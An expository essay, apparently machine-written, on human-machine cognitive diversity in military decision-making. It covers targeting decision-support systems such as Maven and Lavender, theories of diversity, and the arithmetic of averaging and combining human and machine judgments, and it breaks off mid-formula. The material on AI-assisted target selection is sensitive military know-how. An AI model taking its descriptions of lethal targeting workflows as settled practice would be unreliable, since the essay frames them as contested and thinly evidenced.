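# Human-machine cognitive diversity in military decision-making: benefits, losses and measurement

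## Command decisions and the machines that now assist them

Human-machine cognitive diversity is the difference between how people and computers work towards an answer. Armed forces are interested in it because they increasingly have officers and computers work on the same problem, hoping that two different kinds of reasoning will produce better decisions than officers reach alone.

Command decisions are choices that someone with military authority makes, with the help of a staff, about what a force should do, such as where to cross a river, when to commit the reserve or whether to strike a particular building. Until recently, that help came almost entirely from other officers. The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, December 2026) that AI differs from earlier military technology because it affects the thinking behind a strategy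 as well as the means of carrying it out. A longer-range gun changes what a commander can do, while software that proposes plans also affects which plans the commander considers.

### From mission to orders

Suppose a division of perhaps 15,000 soldiers has three days to open a crossing over a defended river. The order from the headquarters above it contains a mission (the task and its purpose) and a statement of intent, which describes how things should stand when the operation is over. The statement of intent helps subordinates act sensibly even if the plan fails or they lose radio contact.

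The commander holds authority over the division and answers for the result. The staff are officers, including legal advisers, who work for the commander in sections such as intelligence, operations, supply and artillery. They produce information, plans and advice, but have no authority of their own over the fighting units.

The intelligence section builds a picture of the enemy's positions and strength, the ground, the weather and what the enemy will probably do next. Much of this information is uncertain, and some is out of date when it arrives. Meanwhile, planners work out the tasks the mission implies, such as finding bridging equipment, and draft several courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the mission. Here one might send light infantry over a northern ford at night, another might bridge the wide southern stretch behind heavy artillery fire, and a third might feign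 the first in order to carry out the second.

The staff then play each plan through, with one officer acting as the enemy, and note where it fails. They compare the remaining plans on criteria such as speed, likely casualties and fuel, and recommend one. The commander chooses, and may merge two plans or send all of them back. The staff write the orders, and the units move. As reports come in, for example that a ford is deeper than the map showed, the commander revises the plan, often within minutes and without repeating the whole procedure. The US Army's formal version, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, and other NATO armies use similar procedures.

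Strikes on particular targets follow a shorter chain. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) describes how soldiers find potential targets, identify and locate them, keep only those that are lawful and valid, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire. Most public information about AI in headquarters concerns this chain. Targeting is in one respect an easier problem than the river crossing, because somebody may later be able to check whether a vehicle was a missile launcher, while nobody can check whether the southern crossing would have gone better than the northern one.

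### Where machines enter

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, predictions or recommended actions, which the person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists tasks that military systems can now help with, including recognising friendly and enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies and generating courses of action. Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and to search databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool reports from battlefield sensors. Most military decision-support systems were still in research and development when Kahn and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

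Much of what these systems do is join data, which involves little reasoning. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how analysts used to go from one disconnected terminal to the next, sometimes carrying printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Maven programme, estimated that analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data together. This makes the machines harder to evaluate, because if decisions improve after a headquarters installs such a system, better-organised information may be the whole explanation.

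The label covers more than the joining of data. It also includes programs that produce their outputs in quite different ways, so an officer who checks them has to look for different mistakes in each.

A predictive classifier assigns inputs to categories. Developers train it on many labelled examples, such as aerial images that people have marked "launcher" or "truck", and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. It then gives each new image a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed launchers but more false alarms. When the target is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. In an invented example, a classifier screens 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. That makes 90 correct flags and 198 false alarms,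 so fewer than one flag in three is right. Classifiers also do worse when conditions differ from those in the training examples. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had gone back to the developers to improve it.

An optimiser works without examples. Someone specifies a quantity to minimise or maximise and the constraints on the answer, and the program searches the permitted options for the best one. Suppose the aim is to minimise total time, and battery A can hit target 1 in four minutes and target 2 in six, while battery B needs five and twelve. A hurried officer gives target 1 to the faster battery, which leaves B with target 2 and a total of sixteen minutes. The optimiser compares both assignments and chooses the reverse, which takes eleven. Anyone can work this out for two batteries, but nobody can for two hundred,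 and at that scale the machine's advantage is easy to demonstrate. Its weakness is that it considers only what the problem statement includes. If that covers only minutes, then the school next to target 2, or the commander's wish to keep battery A hidden until tomorrow, has no effect on the answer.

Developers train language models on very large collections of writing to predict the next fragment of a passage, then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems. Such a model can draft three courses of action for the river crossing, or list objections to the one the staff prefer, without anyone first reducing the matter to categories or numbers. This breadth makes it the most like a staff officer of these programs, and the hardest to check. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, which are less likely than obvious failures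 to put the user on guard. A draft plan may cite a nonexistent road in the same tone as a real one. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French Army has built its own language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff.

### Maven and GenAI.mil

The most widely used military system of this sort in the West, the Maven Smart System, combines all of these. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision classifiers put a yellow box around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the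 labels. When a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries within reach, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Language models came later. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted by CSIS, a former technology chief of the programme said that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models.

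Accounts differ on how far such output shapes the choice of targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that a specialist group still draws up target lists "independent of AI", and that software helps to decide when to strike the targets others have selected (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account of the yellow boxes, or with *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), in which defence officials said they used Maven to identify targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Michael may have meant only the lists that planners prepare in advance.

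Maven has spread quickly. CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has covered every command in the US Marine Corps, including the reserves.

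NATO completed the purchase of its own version on 25 March 2025 (NATO, 2025), and the software reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). NATO's military headquarters published the news on 30 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The alliance's Joint Warfare Centre republished it on 12 August, which is probably why some accounts place the milestone in August. The phrase means that the software met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations. A separate security accreditation cleared it for the classified network. Neither is evidence about the quality of decisions made with it. The NATO version has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, but not everyone with access is keen.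 In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, on 30 November 2026, Colonel Arnel David, who leads the project, complained of fellow colonels who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

The most quoted figure for Maven's benefits comes from Probasco's August 2024 study. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

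This is thin evidence about decisions. It compares exercises, some with live fire at practice targets, with a wartime cell from about twenty years earlier, and sensors and networks had improved in the meantime along with the algorithms. Probasco's comparison doesn't define performance or count wrongly chosen targets, and according to the study, details of a system still in operation were not fit to publish. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold cut in Probasco's comparison is in people. It is reasonable to conclude that the software saves a great deal of staff labour, but the comparison doesn't show whether the 20 chose better or worse than the 2,000. This matters because army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss.

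GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal through which Pentagon personnel can use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes its use for unclassified work, mostly routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Michael's example was a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of the 200 it would once have taken. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not the forces in Central Command.

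Reported counts of GenAI.mil users differ. Michael spoke in June of one and a half million people "using AI every day". By 22 September, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used the portal at least once and about half a million used it nearly every day. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a figure that conflicts with Mazol's unless one of them was out of date or counted something else. Adoption is very wide by any of these figures, but little of the use so far involves command decisions. That may change, because Mazol also said that the department will put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, where operational planning takes place.

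Some officers want machines to do more than assist. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders should treat AI agents (language models equipped with tools, memory and the ability to plan) as subordinates who receive a mission and an intent, while a human remains responsible for the risk. His evidence is a hobby project in which dozens of agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware, so it is weak evidence about war. But the proposal does show that the machine's role in a headquarters is still unsettled. It could be a tool the staff uses, a member of the staff, or a subordinate that takes orders.

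Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters that was about to receive Maven, told Janes in March 2026 that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". User numbers and hours saved do not show whether such a system improves decisions. Suppose that a language model drafted a fourth course of action for the division at the river, and the commander took it. To judge whether the machine's reasoning improved the decision, we could compare it with the choice that the commander and staff would have made alone, the plan that the machine would have produced without them, or the plan that they might have reached by giving the same hour to another experienced officer.

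## What cognitive diversity means and why it might improve decisions

Another experienced officer would also give the division commander a second opinion on the river crossing. A machine is a better use of the hour only if it differs from the commander and staff more than that officer does, in ways relevant to deciding where and how to cross.

Researchers do not agree on which differences count as cognitive diversity. *Cognitive diversity, defined*, a web article, compared more than 60 definitions and found none in consistent use. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, offers the clearest starting point by separating how people picture a problem from how they search for a solution. Page defines a perspective as a representation of the possible solutions, which determines "what is next to what". For example, a cook with a bland soup reaches for the cumin, sees the curry powder beside it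 and uses that instead. If the jars had been arranged by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon. A heuristic is a method of search, such as trying the next jar along. In a headquarters, one planner may picture a river crossing as a row of sites and consider one ford after another, while another may picture it as a timetable of enemy reserves and consider different nights at the same ford.

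According to the Santa Fe Institute, Page's later work adds information and knowledge to the list. It leaves out memory capacity and reaction time, according to *Book summary*, a digest of Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*. Differences in memory and reaction time are modest between two people but among the largest between a person and a computer. For people and machines, cognitive diversity therefore means differences in what decision-makers know, how they represent a problem and how they search for an answer, with memory and speed counted as part of the search. Two decision-makers can differ in one of these respects and match in the others.

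Some definitions of cognitive diversity also include values. The Diversity Project's *Cognitive Diversity in Asset Management* (2025), written for investment firms, includes preferences alongside information and ways of thinking. Two officers who agree on every fact about a river may still choose different crossings because one accepts more casualties to save a day. Software can differ in a similar way, through the objective its developers give it. A machine can correct an error if it has data on a minefield that the staff missed, but it corrects nothing by trading lives for time at a rate the commander rejects, because that decision belongs to the commander. At most, it makes the trade-off explicit. A description of how two decision-makers differ should therefore include their values, but it is safer not to count differences in values as useful.

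### Neighbouring ideas

Demographic diversity means difference in sex, age, ethnicity and similar characteristics. Page treats it as distinct from cognitive diversity, though the two often occur together because people draw their perspectives partly from their lives. A machine has no life experience of its own, but its training data was written by people who do.

Division of roles is easily confused with cognitive diversity, which concerns two judgements on the same question. In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), the historian of war Lawrence Freedman observes that when missiles are seconds away, only a computer can work out their paths and which interceptors are within reach. Nobody does the same calculation alongside it. The force gains from the computer's speed, and would gain as much if the computer reasoned exactly like a person but a million times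 faster. Research papers use the word "team" for many arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 of them into five types, and they question whether findings from one type apply to another.

Open disagreement is a behaviour, and it does not reliably show whether people think differently. An officer appointed to criticise a commander's plan will object to it even if they both see the situation the same way. An officer who sees it differently may keep quiet in front of a general.

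Two judges are statistically independent if, on cases of the same kind, each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is. Two lieutenants from the same course may be nearly independent even though they think alike, if their mistakes come from each occasionally misreading a map when tired. An engineer and an intelligence officer may be far from independent because both trusted the same wrong report.

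### Three hard cases

Suppose a fault in a drone's navigation places every vehicle it films two kilometres too far south. A classifier labels the vehicles, a language model summarises the reports, and both outputs put the enemy on the southern stretch of the river. The two programs are diverse in how they represent the problem and how they search for a solution, but the error is in the information they share. Adding a third program that uses the same drone data would not help, but a scout on the riverbank would, because the scout's information does not depend on the drone.

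An enemy can also deliberately make different models fail together. Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Concept information note 4*, written for the UK Ministry of Defence, warn that an input altered to fool one model can often fool models of a different design, so even a real difference in representation may protect less than it seems to. Commanders can also make the same errors as the machine when they see the battlefield mainly through Maven's screen, because both then rely on nearly the same information, however differently they reason.

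The second case is a language model trained on the commander's own doctrine and past decisions. An article on AI in battlegroups in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a hypothetical agent called Niner+ that trains beside one commander for years and learns that person's style. The agent is also meant to watch the commander's blind spots. Under a similar proposal in War on the Rocks, the US Army would capture data about leaders' decisions and use it to refine its algorithms.

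The more closely a program learns to resemble a commander, the less likely it is to catch that commander's mistakes, but Niner+ could still catch lapses. If the commander forgets the fuel trucks at four in the morning, a tireless program with a record of what the commander normally does can flag the omission. It is unlikely to catch an assumption that the commander, the doctrine and the training data all share, such as the belief that nobody bridges a river before silencing the enemy's guns. The commander and the program therefore differ in stamina and memory, but hardly at all in knowledge or representation.

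Armies already train people in a similar way. Another article in The Cove criticises the Australian Army for teaching all its officers one step-by-step planning process, and with it one way of thinking. But the same article cites a 1995 US Army test in which groups of divisional planners who followed a structured process did better than other groups, so uniformity can be useful. A model steeped in doctrine may be a good assistant but add little diversity.

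The third case is a machine whose workings look nothing like human reasoning but whose answer always matches the officer's. Page counts two heuristics that lead to different improvements as three, because someone can also combine them, but counts two that lead to the same solution as one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reach a matching conclusion in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Their mathematical model records whether the human, the machine and the final decision were right in each case, but not how the answers were reached. By that measure the machine adds nothing, since it is wrong whenever the officer is. It could even do harm if the staff mistook its agreement for independent confirmation.

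In practice, nobody can confirm that a machine will always agree with the officers. It may match their answers on a thousand training problems and differ on the next one, and only then would its unusual reasoning help or harm the decision.

These cases are a reason to define diversity by how judges reach their judgments and to treat their errors separately. If diversity meant erring on different cases, the claim that diverse partners err on different cases would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

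### From groups of people to people with machines

The belief that such differences help comes largely from research on people. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) traces part of that research. In 2004 James Surowiecki described crowds as wise when their members are diverse, independent and decentralised and there is a way to aggregate their views. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues showed that social influence reduces that diversity and can make the group less accurate. Page and Lu Hong contributed a theorem on when a random team of problem solvers beats a team of the best individuals. One of its conditions is that the team has more than a handful of members, drawn from a large pool, and a commander with one machine does not meet it. A reply to Page, *On the Diversity of Diversity* (2007), objected that real workplaces are less tidy than his frameworks.

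A second line of research began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and considered the rare case in which the person should overrule the formula. A formula may be good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can do better. Campagner and colleagues still call these "broken leg" cases.

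Recent work on AI joins the two lines under the name complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán define it exactly in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Let L be the error that a decision-maker makes over a set of cases whose right answers are known. The team achieves complementarity if

L(team) < L(human) and L(team) < L(machine).

This is the same as synergy, in which the team does better than the better of its two members. The team's answer may be one that neither member proposed, just as a commander may merge two courses of action into a third. A study from NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control, stresses the importance of preserving cognitive diversity when people and AI decide together.

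### The argument in four premises

Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, gives the military argument in its usual short form. Machine and biological intelligence work by different mechanics, so they bring different strengths, and when these "are optimally combined" the team outperforms both. A good deal is packed into that condition. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People and machines reason differently about the same problem.
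2. As a result, they go wrong on different cases.
3. When their answers differ, the team can tell whom to follow.
4. It can do so in the time available.

If all four hold, the team beats the human alone and the machine alone.

People and an AI can make different mistakes and still gain little from working together. In one of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, people made 1,548 judgements from MRI scans. On their own, they were right 76 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, but their mistakes differed enough that at least one of the two was right in nearly 95 per cent of cases. When shown the AI's answer, people were right 77 per cent of the time. They missed most of the possible gain because they did not know when to accept the AI's answer over their own.

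A force with a more modest aim needs much less of the argument. If it wants only to beat its unaided officers, a machine that is better on every single case will do, provided the officers follow it. No diversity is necessary for that. The four premises matter when the claim is that the officer should stay in the decision because the officer makes it more accurate. (There are legal and moral reasons to keep an officer there as well, but they do not depend on accuracy.)

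To support the claim that people and machines reason differently, military writers mostly offer lists. Experiments can test whether officers and machines err on different cases, whether officers know whom to follow, and whether they have time to find out. Kahn and colleagues tested the second question on West Point cadets.

### Lists of strengths, and how they age

Walker and Smeddle quote a list that Hoffman and colleagues published in 2002. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, a 2019 paper on military intelligence networks, Preece and Cerutti take their list from a 2012 article by Crouser and Chang. Ryseff offers a more recent list.

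| List | People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2002, in Walker and Smeddle | improvising, flexible procedures, judgement, inductive reasoning | fast responses, repetitive and routine tasks, deductive reasoning |
| Crouser and Chang, 2012, in Preece and Cerutti | seeing and hearing, social and cultural awareness, creativity, broad background knowledge | storing, moving and manipulating large volumes of data, "bias-free analysis" |
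| Ryseff, 2024 | tacit knowledge, context, why the enemy has put vehicles in a certain place, whom to fight | remembering and analysing masses of data, accurate repetition, superhuman response times |

These lists have gone out of date, because machines now do some of what the human column describes. Inductive reasoning means drawing a general rule from examples, which is roughly how developers train a classifier. Maven's vision models now do some of the visual work, and a language model has broader background knowledge than any staff officer. Preece and Cerutti were careful to tie the human column to "current machine capabilities". Ryseff was less careful and wrote that AI will not understand why a battalion's vehicles are where they are, but the former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS described language models helping analysts with that kind of question. US Army War College Press'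 *Fighting with Data* (2026) includes "generating candidate explanations" in the work that machines are taking over. The machine column also needs qualifying, since *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) points to ample evidence that machine analysis can be biased.

Old lists are still influential. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), which is meant to guide British developments until about 2030, names Walker and Smeddle's note among the documents underpinning it, and so draws indirectly on a comparison from 2002.

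Some entries do not go out of date, because they concern authority. In another foreword to *Human, Machine, War*, General James Rainey, writing as head of US Army Futures Command, assigns people the tasks of exercising judgement, deciding when to use lethal force and practising the art of command. Freedman writes that machines "can tell you how to fight wars but not why". Becoming more capable would not give a machine the right to decide whom a country fights. But because these entries concern who ought to decide, whatever the quality of the reasoning on either side, they are not evidence that people and machines reason differently.

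It is more reliable to ask where a difference comes from. Rastogi and colleagues go through the parts of a decision: the objective, the measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about, the information available, past experience, models of how the world works, and perception. Differences in information will probably last longest. A doctor sees the patient in the room and a judge meets the defendant, and neither can put everything they notice into a database. The division commander has heard a brigade commander's voice on the radio and thinks the man is exhausted. Even a much better machine will lack that impression if nobody records it.

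Humans and machines also differ in experience. A classifier typically learns from many examples of one task, with the same few facts about each, while an officer has seen far fewer cases but can draw on a lifetime of other experience to judge them. This contrast is weaker for language models, whose representation of a river crossing probably draws heavily on what officers have written about river crossings. As these models improve, they may reason more like a good staff officer, which would improve their advice but reduce the cognitive diversity they add.

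The first premise seems to hold, though more plainly for an officer and an optimiser than for an officer and a language model. Developers can also choose to widen the difference. Ryseff's example is a model for finding roadside bombs. The easiest way to get a high score is to train it on badly hidden bombs, which soldiers tend to find anyway. Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 bombs (the numbers are invented). A first model finds 80, but soldiers also find 65 of those, so together they find 85. A second model looks far worse on its own because it finds only 25, but these are all among the 30 that the soldiers missed, so together they find 95.

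### Layton's argument about positional warfare

Real differences in thinking do not always help. Page notes that someone who thinks about car parts by colour will have few ideas for saving fuel. In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (RUSI, 2025), Peter Layton, an associate fellow of the London defence institute RUSI, accepts that machines reason quite unlike people but suggests that this may push armies into a worse way of fighting.

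The argument starts from two styles of war, manoeuvre and positional warfare. Manoeuvre aims to surprise enemy commanders so badly that their will to resist collapses. Judging how close they are to collapse is qualitative, and in Layton's view AI can neither understand nor quantify it. Positional warfare places forces where the enemy must attack at a disadvantage, then wears the attacker down. Destroyed tanks, dead soldiers and remaining shells can be counted, so a machine can model them. A team that includes a machine will therefore lean towards positional fighting without anyone having decided on it, and if both sides have such teams, the front may stagnate. At the river, a program could readily score the southern crossing by enemy guns destroyed per shell, but the northern feint depends on whether one general will believe it, which the program has no way to score.

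Layton offers two cases. Ukraine's forces widely adopted the Delta system in 2023, the year the war there became positional, though Layton calls a connection between the two "conceivable, but unprovable". In Gaza, Lavender listed many foot soldiers, who were easier to find than senior commanders. Israeli forces struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, and officers often approved a recommendation after 20 seconds. More than 14 months later, the army was still wearing Hamas down.

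The Ukrainian example is weak. Delta mostly pools reports rather than recommending a style of war, and minefields and drones can explain a static front without it. The armies of 1915 also dug in, without computers. Lavender is a better example, but its influence is hard to separate from the Israeli command's own choices, and the 20-second approvals suggest a failure to check advice more than an alien way of reasoning.

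The best reply uses Layton's own description of machine learning as optimising a task while "unconcerned about what the task is". If that is right, any leaning towards attrition comes from whoever chose the task, not from the machine. An optimiser set the task of getting a brigade behind the enemy in the fewest hours will propose movement. Ryseff reports that AI built for strategy games beats people by coordinating thousands of scattered units so that they "march divided, fight united". This is manoeuvre by most definitions, although a game has a clear score and involves no real fear. Language models weaken the argument further because they can compare two deception plans in words, without reducing either to a number.

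*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a small experiment at Fort Leavenworth that directly tested whether planning software makes officers command "by the book and by numbers" and makes their plans easier for an enemy to predict. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part. One team planned by hand, and the other used software that included a planning aid called CADET. The experimenters found no evidence of a cookbook approach. But the trial had only two teams, an Army laboratory both sponsored and ran it, and the kind of drift Layton fears might take months to appear.

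The part of Layton's argument that holds up is that an easily measured quantity can be a poor substitute for the one that matters. Rastogi and colleagues make the same point in general form. Their example is a program that hospitals used to predict which patients needed care. It used the cost of past treatment as a measure of need because cost was in the records, and this contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. An army can count destroyed vehicles but not the will to resist, so it tends to use the vehicle count to judge the enemy's will. Staffs did this long before AI, as the American body counts in Vietnam showed. Software may make the habit harder to notice, because somebody chose the quantity months earlier and the officers on duty see only a ranked list.

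## The arithmetic of combining two judgments

If an officer and a machine reason differently, how much better they can decide together depends on how often they make the same mistakes and how the team combines their answers. The easiest case is a numerical estimate, such as the hours until an enemy brigade reaches the river, because two judges who disagree can average their answers.

### Averaging two estimates

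Suppose the brigade will arrive in 12 hours. The intelligence officer estimates 8 hours, which is four too low, and a program estimates 18, which is six too high. The average of the two estimates is 13 hours, which is only one too high.

Statisticians usually measure error by its square, which penalises large misses heavily. The estimates of 8 and 18 hours have squared errors of 16 and 36, which average 26. The averaged estimate of 13 hours has a squared error of only 1. The difference of 25 is the diversity of the two estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own average. Each estimate lies 5 hours from 13, and 5 squared is 25.

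The same relation holds for any number of judges. Let T be the truth, x one judge's estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Each judge's error splits into two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over the judges. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above and below m cancel out, and rearranging the rest gives

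squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. Diversity is never negative, so a commander who does not know which estimate is better can expect to do at least as well by averaging the two as by picking one at random.

It is harder for the average to beat the better judge. Suppose the program had estimated 6 hours instead of 18. The errors are still four and six hours, so the average squared error is still 26. But both estimates are now too early, their diversity is only 1, and the average of 7 hours has a squared error of 25, which is worse than the officer's 16. The average of two estimates beats the better one only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the worse error is less than three times the better.

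Because of that limit, the identity does not justify seeking diversity for its own sake. If the program had said 30 hours, diversity would have risen from 25 to 121, but the average squared error would have risen even more, from 26 to 170. The average estimate would have been 19 hours, which is seven hours off. Romaniega points out that Page overlooked this in a lecture when he blamed the madness of crowds on "like-minded individuals who are all incorrect". A crowd whose members disagree widely can also be badly wrong. Romaniega acknowledges that Page correctly warns against simply choosing the forecasters who differ most in *The Diversity Bonus*.

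Squared error also penalizes early and late estimates equally when they are off by the same amount, but a commander may consider one worse than the other. A division may lose its bridge if it expects the enemy four hours too late, but it loses only a few hours of rest if it expects them four hours too early.

### Adding judges who share errors

We need many cases to tell whether ten programs help more than one, because in any single case luck largely decides which side of the truth an estimate falls on. Suppose n judges are equally good and unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average zero. Let s² be each judge's average squared error, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

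Squaring the average error means multiplying every judge's error by every judge's error, adding up the n² products and dividing by n². In n of the products a judge is paired with itself, and these average s². The other n(n − 1) pair two different judges and average rs². So

expected squared error of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Suppose each judge's error has variance s². Averaging the estimates of ten models whose errors correlate at 0.6 reduces the variance to 0.64s². Averaging two judges whose errors are uncorrelated reduces it to 0.5s², so the pair does better than the ten models. If each judge is typically four hours out, averaging reduces the typical error to 3.2 hours for the ten models and 2.8 hours for the pair.

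Adding more models would hardly help. As n grows, the formula approaches rs², so even a thousand such models leave about 0.6s². Two judges whose errors correlate at 0.2 do equally well. A headquarters that already has several similar language models may therefore gain more from a differently built program or a scout on the riverbank than from another model of the same kind.

The formula leaves out any bias the judges share, such as the one caused by the drone's navigation fault, and averaging does not correct it.

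### Yes-or-no judgments

When two partners disagree about whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, the team cannot average a yes and a no, so it has to follow one partner.

If a human is right 80 per cent of the time, a machine is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 68 of 100 cases (0.80 × 0.85). Only the machine is right in 17, only the human in 12, and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in 29 cases. At least one of them is right in 97, so the best possible combined accuracy is 97 per cent, which the team reaches if it follows the right partner whenever they disagree.

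The team's score depends on how it settles the 29 disagreements, because it will get the 68 cases where both are right anyway and has no warning about the 3 where both are wrong. To beat the machine's 85, it must settle more than 17 of the 29 correctly, or over 58.6 per cent. A team that tosses a coin settles 14.5 correctly on average and scores 82.5, which is better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone.

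Augmentation means the team does better than the human alone, here by scoring above 80. Synergy means it does better than the better of its two members, here by scoring above 85. The coin toss achieves augmentation without synergy, as does always following the machine, which scores exactly 85. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar observe that many studies have found augmentation mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised.

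To achieve synergy, the team must sometimes overrule the machine, and be right more often than wrong when it does. Suppose the commander overrules the machine in nine of the 29 disagreements, correctly in six and mistakenly in three. The team then scores 88, gaining 3 of the possible 12 points over the machine alone. A commander who overruled it in all 29 would be right in only 12, and the team would score 80.

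The possible gain depends on how much the two partners' errors overlap. Throughout the table, one partner is right 80 times in 100 and the other 85, and only the overlap changes.

| Cases out of 100 | Human errs whenever the machine does | Errors independent | Never both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Only the machine right | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Only the human right | 0 | 12 | 15 |
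| Both wrong | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Best possible combined accuracy | 85% | 97% | 100% |

A team's accuracy can exceed that of its better member by at most the share of cases in which only the weaker member is right. If the human errs whenever the machine does, that share is zero, and a commander choosing between their judgments cannot do better than always following the machine.

The overlap also affects how much confidence agreement should give a commander. With independent errors, the partners agree in 71 cases and are right in 68 of those, or 96 per cent. If the human errs whenever the machine does, they agree in 95 cases and are right in 80, or 84 per cent, so their agreement is no more reassuring than the machine's answer alone.

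Chess gives an idea of how much of the possible gain a team can capture in practice. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired two programs of similar strength. Maia had learned from human games and imitated human play, while Leela had learned only by playing against itself. They played as a team against a third program, and when they wanted different moves, a "manager" chose between them. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, the average scores over 1,000 games were:

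| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine choosing between them | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A network trained to learn which partner to trust in which position | 0.54 |
| A manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The engine did little better as a manager when it searched further ahead, though at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it misjudged how its weaker partners would follow up the moves it picked. Being good at a task and knowing whom to trust with it are partly different skills, so the best tactician on a staff may not be the best person to settle disagreements between the staff and a machine. When the researchers made Leela much stronger than Maia, the engine and the trained network no longer achieved synergy as managers, though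 the simulating manager still did. But the simulating manager could predict the opponent's replies exactly, which no commander can do.

### When a weaker partner helps

In the vehicle example, the human was less accurate than the machine but could still improve the combined judgment. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much less accurate a partner can be before it would be more useful to pair the stronger judge with another of its own kind (*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*).

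In their model, each judge gives every possible label for an image a score, made up of a signal and some noise. Let h be the strength of the human's signal compared with the noise, and m the strength of the machine's. The accuracy of a pair rises with a quantity Q, provided that somebody combines the two sets of scores in the best way:

Q² for two humans = 2h²/(1 + r(HH))

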